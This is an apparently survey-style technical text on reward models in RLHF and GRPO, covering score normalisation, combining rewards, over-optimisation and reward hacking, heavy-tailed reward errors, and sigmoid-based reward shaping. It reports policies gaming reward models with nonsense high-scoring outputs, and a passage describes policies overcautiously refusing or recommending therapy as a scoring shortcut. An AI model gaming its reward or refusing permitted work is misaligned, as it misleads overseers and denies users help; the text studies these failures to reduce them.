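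According to Lambert, many PPO implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while many GRPO implementations add it to the loss separately. With a separate penalty, the scale of the raw scores doesn't affect the overall balance between reward and penalty, but that balance varies between prompts. In raw-score units, the penalty's effective coefficient is β times the group's standard deviation. This coefficient is 700 times as large for prompt Q as for prompt P, so the policy can move as far from the reference policy for a gain of 0.01 points on P as for a gain of 7 points on Q.

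### The case for dropping the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. When several responses are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies that noise to the size of a real difference. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a Bradley-Terry-style reward, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o, from 57.0% to 61.2%. On creative writing prompts from Arena Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems where a program scored each answer 0 or 1.

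With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation mainly changes how much each prompt counts. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 when the group is evenly split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) criticises the division for giving extra weight to prompts that the policy has nearly mastered or nearly always fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason.

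*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what each version maximises when groups are large. If p is the share of correct answers to a prompt, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p). Under GRPO, a small improvement at a success rate of 1% therefore counts about five times as much as one at 50%. Lambert points out that this can be useful, because a prompt that gets just one correct answer may be a hard problem that the policy can learn a lot from.

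Papers also disagree about how the division affects noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) says it reduces the variance of the gradient and makes training more stable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so a hundredth of the variance means a hundred times the error. Both can be right, because the division stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating a batch but magnifies the noise on prompts with closely spaced scores.

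*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training language models to recommend items. When the reward was the share of people who had named an item, an item named by one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained successfully once the researchers controlled the length of its responses, and the division helped that model. The researchers therefore describe this magnification of a single vote as a worst case.

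Dropping the division also has drawbacks. In tests reported in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model learning to call software tools improved as much in correctness without the division as with it, but its reward for correct formatting failed to converge. The formatting reward was 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, so without the division, groups that differed only in formatting probably gave much weaker signals than groups that differed in correctness.

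For learned scores, the noise argument is a good reason to avoid dividing by each group's standard deviation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) still did so in *WorldPM*, when they trained language models with GRPO on a learned preference model. A developer who drops this division must again choose β to suit the scale of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a reasonable compromise, because it removes the overall scale but keeps a gap of 0.01 on one prompt much smaller than a gap of 7 on another.

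### Adding several reward models

When developers add the scores of several reward models, the model whose scores vary most has the most influence on the total, even if the developers want helpfulness and safety to count equally.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum of raw scores | Sum after whitening each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.22 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.22 |

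Response A has the highest raw sum of helpfulness and safety scores, even though it is the least safe. Helpfulness has 25 times the variance of safety here, so safety barely affects the ranking. After whitening, B ranks first. Best-of-n therefore depends on scale when two models' scores are added, although multiplying either model's scores by ten would leave that model's own ranking unchanged.

GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation can't correct differences in scale between rewards, because it happens after the scores have been added. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that a high-variance reward can dominate both the sum and the advantage, even if the developer has given the others substantial weights. In a three-reward example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward accounts for 91% of the total that sets the denominator.

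Liu and colleagues instead divide each reward by its own standard deviation within the group, add the results, and normalise the sum across the batch. This also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose each response in a group of two can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns nothing, GRPO gives the second the same advantage whether it earns one point or two, whereas separate normalisation doubles the advantage when it earns both. In tests with a length limit, this method improved accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition by up to 6.3 percentage points over GRPO.

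The method has the same weakness as GRPO when a learned score is noisy. If all the responses to a recipe request are equally safe, the safety model's scores may differ only by noise. Dividing them by their tiny standard deviation then gives that noise as much weight as a real difference in helpfulness. Scaling each reward model's scores once, based on a broad sample of responses, avoids this.

Equal spreads also don't guarantee equal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that correlated rewards reinforce each other even after separate normalisation. Two helpfulness models might have a correlation of 0.9, with a safety model uncorrelated with both. An equally weighted sum of the three normalised scores then has a covariance of 1.9 with each helpfulness score but only 1 with the safety score, so the developer has almost counted helpfulness twice.

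### Does only the order matter?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. The argument has three premises:

- Developers use a reward model to find better responses, so it doesn't have to predict how often people agree.
- Any increasing function of the true reward puts the responses in the same order as the true reward does.
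- Optimising the transformed reward gives the same result as optimising the true one.

Developers could therefore replace the Bradley-Terry loss with any method that learns the right order. The paper suggests an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The logit of that prediction becomes the score.

The premise about what developers need is reasonable for best-of-n, but less so for filtering or for deciding which cases to send to human reviewers, where probabilities are useful. The premise about order is a mathematical fact. The premise about optimisation is true only for some methods. The paper names "sampling-based optimization", which includes best-of-n, and contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward. Fine-tuning resembles a contextual bandit if the whole response counts as one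 action, and a policy that could write the highest-scoring response to every prompt would need only the order.

Real policies can't always produce the highest-scoring response. A KL penalty makes training weigh score against distance from the reference policy, so the size of the scores affects the balance. Even without a penalty, limited training forces compromises. Suppose training can reach either a steady policy whose responses always score 4, or an erratic one whose responses score 9 half the time and 0 the other half. The erratic policy is preferred because its average is higher, at 4.5. If the developer takes the square root of every score, the steady policy averages 2 and the erratic one 1.5, so the steady policy is preferred even though every response keeps its rank.

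The size of the score also determines how much a ranking mistake matters. Suppose a good response scores 2 and the reward model wrongly scores a bad one higher. Best-of-n picks the bad response whether it scores 3 or 30. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response relative to the good one by 2.7 if the bad response scores 3, and by about 1.4 trillion if it scores 30. The paper proves that a model which agrees with almost all the annotators' labels will also order most pairs correctly by true quality, but the proof does not limit the size of the remaining errors.

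The proposed classifier would also need its own β. Its logit describes how likely a response is to be preferred to a typical alternative, so the difference between two logits isn't the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other.

When the size of the score affects training, the Bradley-Terry model gives developers no reason to choose one scale over another. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was "no good reason" to use the preference score directly as the reward, but they did so for simplicity, because earlier work had. In a footnote, they suggested that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve a policy's worst responses. The square root in the example above penalises low scores in this way, since a fall in score from 4 to 0 lowers the reward by 2, while a rise from 4 to 9 raises it by only 1. Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transformations also change how much the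 reward rises when a policy improves a poor response compared with a good one.

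## What happens when a model is optimised towards very high scores

Optimisation pushes a model towards the responses that the reward model scores highest, and those scores are the least reliable. One reason is that few labelled responses score near the top. Better responses are also harder to rank. Bai and colleagues' final reward model matched crowdworkers' preferences on 74% of pairs from their early language models, but on only 67% of pairs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

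A response can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so picking the top scorer favours both quality and overrating. If 100 essays are equally good and their scores differ only by error, the top scorer is the most overrated essay.

### How much of a gain is real

In the simplest case, we can calculate how much of a high score is error. Let X be a response's true reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. The best prediction of X from the proxy reward is then a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Since Z is independent of X, the covariance is just Var(X). For a response with a proxy reward of s, the expected true reward is therefore

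E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

The expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed but stays within a narrow range. The table applies the formula to best-of-n, with the standard deviation of true rewards set to 1.

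| Standard deviation of the error | Responses sampled | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Doubling the error increases the proxy gain and reduces the true gain. But at each error level the true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, 50% in the upper rows and 20% in the lower ones, so errors of this kind slow true improvement but never reverse it.

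### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Real reward models can do worse than the formula predicts. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO. The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and later fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

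One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100 responses, the one it scored highest was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

Results on single prompts were erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so sampling 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms) and a d of about 2.4. The fitted curves are

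best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial rise, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the largest gain is 1.25, at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

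Bai and colleagues found that the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explain that a small change to the policy's probabilities raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data didn't raise the gold reward, but one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

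PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar changes in reward, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide for the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be especially sensitive to their training settings.

They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. The independent error in the formula above, by contrast, is no larger for unusual responses than for ordinary ones.

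The gold model also makes errors. Out of 30,000 responses to the riddle, the proxy gave its highest score to a confused sentence about potholes. The gold model gave this sentence a reward of 0.55, slightly more than it gave "A sponge". These experiments measure only the difference between the two reward models, so they miss any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### Two reward models from one dataset

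To check for inflated scores, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one reward model and used the other only for evaluation. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave the policy a higher average score than the evaluation model did. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem than smaller ones.

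The gap between the scores shows that the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to one reward model, but not whether the responses had become worse. It also doesn't reveal errors that the two reward models share. For example, if annotators in both halves preferred confident answers to correct ones, both reward models would overrate the same responses and their scores could keep agreeing.

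A policy can also be over-optimised for one quality while another still has room to improve. Earlier in the project, Anthropic's policy reached harmlessness scores in the upper tail of those in its comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range of the data. Policies from this period often gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy when a user expressed slight displeasure.

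The way Anthropic collected the labels probably contributed to this. Crowdworkers continued each conversation from the response they had picked as more harmful, so the reward model's training data contained many examples of what to avoid but few skilled answers to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind. A flat refusal was therefore an easy way to score highly. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

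### How far more labels help

Retraining the reward model during policy training, with new labels, can cover the responses that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the final gold reward is higher than with a single stage by β · d · log k. Four stages would add about 1.4 · β · d. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which they did not test. It must also fail for very short stages, because the formula gives unlimited reward as the number of stages grows.

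Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, set out to find how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the largest possible gain is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

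where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula treats optimisation as a search for the largest of many random numbers. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K nats allows a search over about e^K responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this theory, provide no information about any others. The smaller of these two numbers of responses determines the gain.

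More labels therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1%, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit from about 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Once M is large, doubling the number of comparisons supports only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons (M). They then applied best-of-n to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n. For the smallest proxy size, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The trend also held when they drew labels at random from the gold model's preference probabilities, which reversed a third of the labels.

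This is strong evidence for diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The square-root curve fitted better for the two larger proxies. The number of training updates rose with the amount of data, from one at 600 comparisons to 500 at 300,000, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

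The researchers used no human labels and trained no policies, but they got similar results when they reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Their law describes the best gain available at each budget, so it doesn't predict how quickly quality falls if a developer optimises past the peak.

### Is the missing ceiling to blame?

The gold reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy reward has a ceiling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The proxy score is a percentage, so an unbounded reward can't have caused the decline.

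Best-of-n gives a more general argument because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the experiments with the 6-billion-parameter gold model, a sigmoid would have kept every proxy reward between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The gold reward would still have declined in exactly the same way under best-of-n, so the lack of an upper bound can't have caused that decline.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward score affects training, so a ceiling on the score can matter. Whether it does depends largely on how quickly scores become rarer as they get higher.

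### When a tiny change earns an enormous reward

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the reference policy's response scores above t is 1/t², for any t above 1. A score above 10,000 then has a chance of one in 100 million. Now change the policy so that this chance is 0.1%, and keep the relative probabilities of all the other responses the same. The KL divergence is

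0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / 0.99999999),

which is about 0.01 nats. The change adds at least 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 points, to the average reward. The actual increase is about 20 points, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000 with this tail.

Rarer and higher scores make the bargain even better:

| Scores above | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence | Minimum gain in average reward |
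|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.001% | 0.00024 nats | 1,000 |

With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty for the first change is 0.001 points of reward. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats, which is a penalty of 5 points at the same β. Under a heavy tail, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalising sum Z is infinite at every value of β.

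The other 99.9% of responses still come from the original distribution. If true quality has a light tail, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is this small. The reward can therefore become very large while the policy is no more useful than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

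The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A policy learns from the responses it samples, and a response with a chance of one in 100 million would probably never appear among two million samples, the number Ziegler and colleagues used. The policy could still approach it gradually by first learning to write similar responses with moderately high scores. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow large. They also note that a bounded reward would prevent the failure the theorem describes.

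Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more heavily for making a very rare response much more common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. For the first change in the table, it is 4.6 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.01. The researchers prove that, for a broad family of heavy tails, limiting this kind of divergence also limits the reward. They deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed in some of their experiments, so those experiments test the remedy but don't show how common the problem is.

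### Why light tails are not enough

If the tails are light, the theory is much more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that:

- the true reward and the error both have light tails,
- the true reward has no upper limit, and
- the error is independent of the true reward.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to believe. It means that a reward model makes errors of the same size on excellent and terrible responses. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. Those errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. A response with a proxy reward of 10 is then almost certainly mediocre with a huge error, because a true reward of 10 is far rarer than an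 error that large. As the proxy reward increases, the expected true reward stops growing. It should approach 1, rather than 0 as they say, because the better responses in that range need a smaller error to reach the same score.

They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why the gold reward declined in the OpenAI experiments, even though the open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They also acknowledge that the errors in OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails.

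*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows how accuracy can rise and then fall as more answers are sampled and the highest-scoring one is chosen. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed, with correct answers scoring higher on average but incorrect answers varying more. The top-scoring answer is usually correct when there are few samples, because of the higher average, but as samples are added, the wider spread eventually produces an incorrect answer that scores higher than any correct one.

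The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ · √(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Setting this equal for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers gives the crossover point:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means are 1 point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, the crossover is at about 260 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2 instead, the crossover is at about 270,000, so small differences in spread move it a lot. The formula is a rough guide to when extra samples become harmful, and it doesn't include how often the language model answers correctly.

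Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. On some sets of problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of sampled responses (n) increased.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of reward-model error when the true reward is bounded. If the error is independent of the true reward, best-of-n keeps improving with normal errors and levels off with errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially. With power-law errors, it eventually does no better than random choice. If the errors are normal but largest on bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than random choice. In one simulation where quality declined for this reason, the reward model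 still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because an outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but a policy is unlikely to start from random text.

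A direct search for token sequences with very high scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. The sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out much higher scores.

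Later measurements also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tail of Skywork-Reward-V2's scores closely matched a normal distribution, and illustrated this with samples of 5,000 scores for a competition mathematics problem. The newer evidence still covers few reward models and mostly mathematical or programming tasks.

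Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores. This index is zero for an exponentially shrinking tail and positive for a power-law tail. The estimates for two versions of a language model differed by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. They also depended on the scale of the scores. Toxicity probabilities seemed to have heavy tails, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, but the tails were light after the probabilities were converted to logits. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether a fitted tail index stayed stable as the cut-off for the tail changed.

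*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt by measuring how far the rewards of the best responses are from the maximum. These rewards already lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how closely responses cluster near the maximum and can't show whether a reward model's raw scores have a heavy tail.

A light-tailed score distribution also doesn't show how a reward model's errors relate to response quality. Gui and colleagues studied that relationship using responses with known correctness. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, failures among the top-scoring responses were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 responses each, one reward model's accuracy clearly declined, but only when the researchers gave it the answers without the question. In that case, its accuracy peaked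 at 4 responses and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

Neither kind of test can rule out problems at much higher levels of optimisation. If one response in a million has an enormous undeserved score, a sample of 16,000 responses has a 1.6% chance of including one. Best-of-n with 32 samples would almost never select such a response either, but reinforcement learning could make them common if the policy ever produced one.

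## Bounding the reward before optimisation

Some researchers transform the reward model's score before optimisation without changing the model itself. They subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, then pass this centred score through a function that flattens as the score rises. Once a response scores far above the reference, a higher score adds almost nothing to the reward that the optimiser receives.

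Centring has to come before the sigmoid, because preference labels don't determine where the scores fall on the curve. In the earlier recipe example, both reward models put recipe A 2 points above recipe B. Without centring, the sigmoid shrinks that gap to 0.22 under Model M and 0.006 under Model N. Subtracting recipe B's score first gives recipe A a score of 2 and recipe B a score of 0 under both models, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88 and 0.50.

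### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues derive a flattening function in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Their aim is a policy that writes what the reference policy would write if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

π(y | x, good) = π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x).

Let u be the reward that the optimiser receives. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the optimal policy is π_ref(y | x) · e^u, divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt x. This policy is the same as the reference policy conditioned on the response being good if e^u = P(good | x, y), so the reward should be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

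Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives that probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score, so

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This is the reward model's training loss with the sign reversed and the reference response treated as the loser of the comparison. Other values of β change the strength of the selection. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy weights each response by the tenth power of its probability of beating the reference, which is its chance of winning all of ten independent comparisons.

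| Centred score | Chance of beating the reference (sigmoid) | Log-sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.007 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |

Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Their centred scores are about 4.6 and 6.9. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative odds of the better response by about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, few people would notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The log-sigmoid preserves nearly all the reward for improving poor responses. Going from a 1% to a 10% chance multiplies the relative odds by 11 under raw scores and by 10 under the log-sigmoid.

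The logarithm also makes sums of rewards meaningful. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements are independent once the response is fixed, the sum of the two rewards is therefore the log of the chance that the response is good on both counts. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw centred scores both add up to 4.39, so training on the raw sum treats them as equal. The log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced response, because its chance of being good on both counts is 0.81, about 1.8 times the other's 0.4455.

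The log-sigmoid never exceeds 0, but it has no lower bound. Well below the reference, it falls by almost a full point for every point the score drops, so a response with a centred score of −20 gets a reward of about −20. One response with a very low score can therefore still give PPO's critic a very large error.

### Choosing the reference response

The reference response determines where the curve flattens. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, a refusal would be too easy to beat, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference level at an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. When they combined the two rewards, the reference levels also acted as weights, because a lower level for one quality makes its reward flatten sooner and leaves the optimiser to improve the other.

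The experiment used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's comparisons, with reward models of 220 million parameters. At every KL divergence tested, the transformed reward gave higher win rates over the starting model than the raw score did. Policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Comparing policies at similar KL divergences rules out the possibility that the transformation helped only by slowing training. Two models served as judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but the other, a general PaLM 2 model, gave the same result.

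Neither centring nor the log-sigmoid worked alone on the helpfulness task. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 did worse than the raw score.

When helpfulness and harmlessness were combined, the sum of transformed rewards also beat a weighted sum of raw scores in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Transforming a single reward can't change which response best-of-n selects, so this gain came from how the sum combines the two qualities.

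### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use the probability itself. Their method, Preference as Reward, gives each response

reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over several reference responses.

"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF", first posted in February 2025 and since revised, centres each response's score by subtracting the score of a reference response from the starting model, then applies a sigmoid. The result is the reward model's own estimate of how often the response would beat one from the starting model. It lies between 0 and 1 and changes fastest at a centred score of 0, where training begins. The experiments used ten reference responses per prompt by default, but one worked about as well. Applying the sigmoid without centring did substantially worse.

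The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, trained with PPO on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After each policy had trained for one pass over the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared its responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for length, and graded its responses on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test, from 0 to 10.

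| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped score | 0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised score | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score from five averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

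A win rate of 0.1% means the policy had broken down. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one policy trained on the raw score began its response with "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Averaging the weights of five reward models also prevented this collapse, without bounding the reward.

### Why clipping failed

Fu and colleagues clipped the reward to within one standard deviation of its mean, but this did no better than using the raw score. They updated the mean and standard deviation during training, so the limits rose with the policy's scores and did not stop them from climbing. For example, if the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 1. If the policy learns to score 10 on average with the same spread, the ceiling rises to 11. In a separate run, a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced over-optimisation.

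Standardising has the same weakness, because a response always gets more reward by scoring further above the recent average. Min-max rescaling also uses running statistics, but it divides by the range of scores seen so far, which grows as the policy produces higher-scoring responses. If the range reaches 20 points, a 1-point gap in raw score becomes a gap of only 0.05 in reward.

That shrinkage makes the results harder to interpret, because all the runs in the table used the same KL coefficient, 0.005. Dividing the scores by 20 has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the coefficient to 0.1, and Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 alone improved the win rate. The sigmoid also strengthens the penalty relative to the raw score, by a factor of at least four, because its slope is never more than a quarter. Some of the advantage of both methods may therefore come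 from a stronger penalty. Tuning the coefficient separately for each method would show how much the shape of the curve adds.

Fu and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to a more stable critic, and the critic's loss was indeed much steadier with the sigmoid. Their theorem adds little to this explanation because it only limits the variance of the discounted reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, and this limit is a million at their setting of 0.999. A simpler and stronger argument is that any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, while raw scores have no such limit.

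### Where the sigmoid helped less

The table compares policies at the end of training, when the raw-score policy was far past its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that win rates stay high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training. Over two passes through the data, the win rate with the sigmoid held up, while those with min-max rescaling and the averaged reward models declined.

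In further tests on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, PPO with the raw score failed on Gemma2-9B, where the win rate fell to zero, and on Llama 3.1 8B. Applying a sigmoid to the score prevented both failures. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward, and under GRPO its final win rate was about 84% with the raw score and 81% with the sigmoid.

The effect was generally smaller under GRPO, which Fu and colleagues expected because GRPO has no critic to destabilise. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which already limits each advantage to 2 in the groups of five they used.

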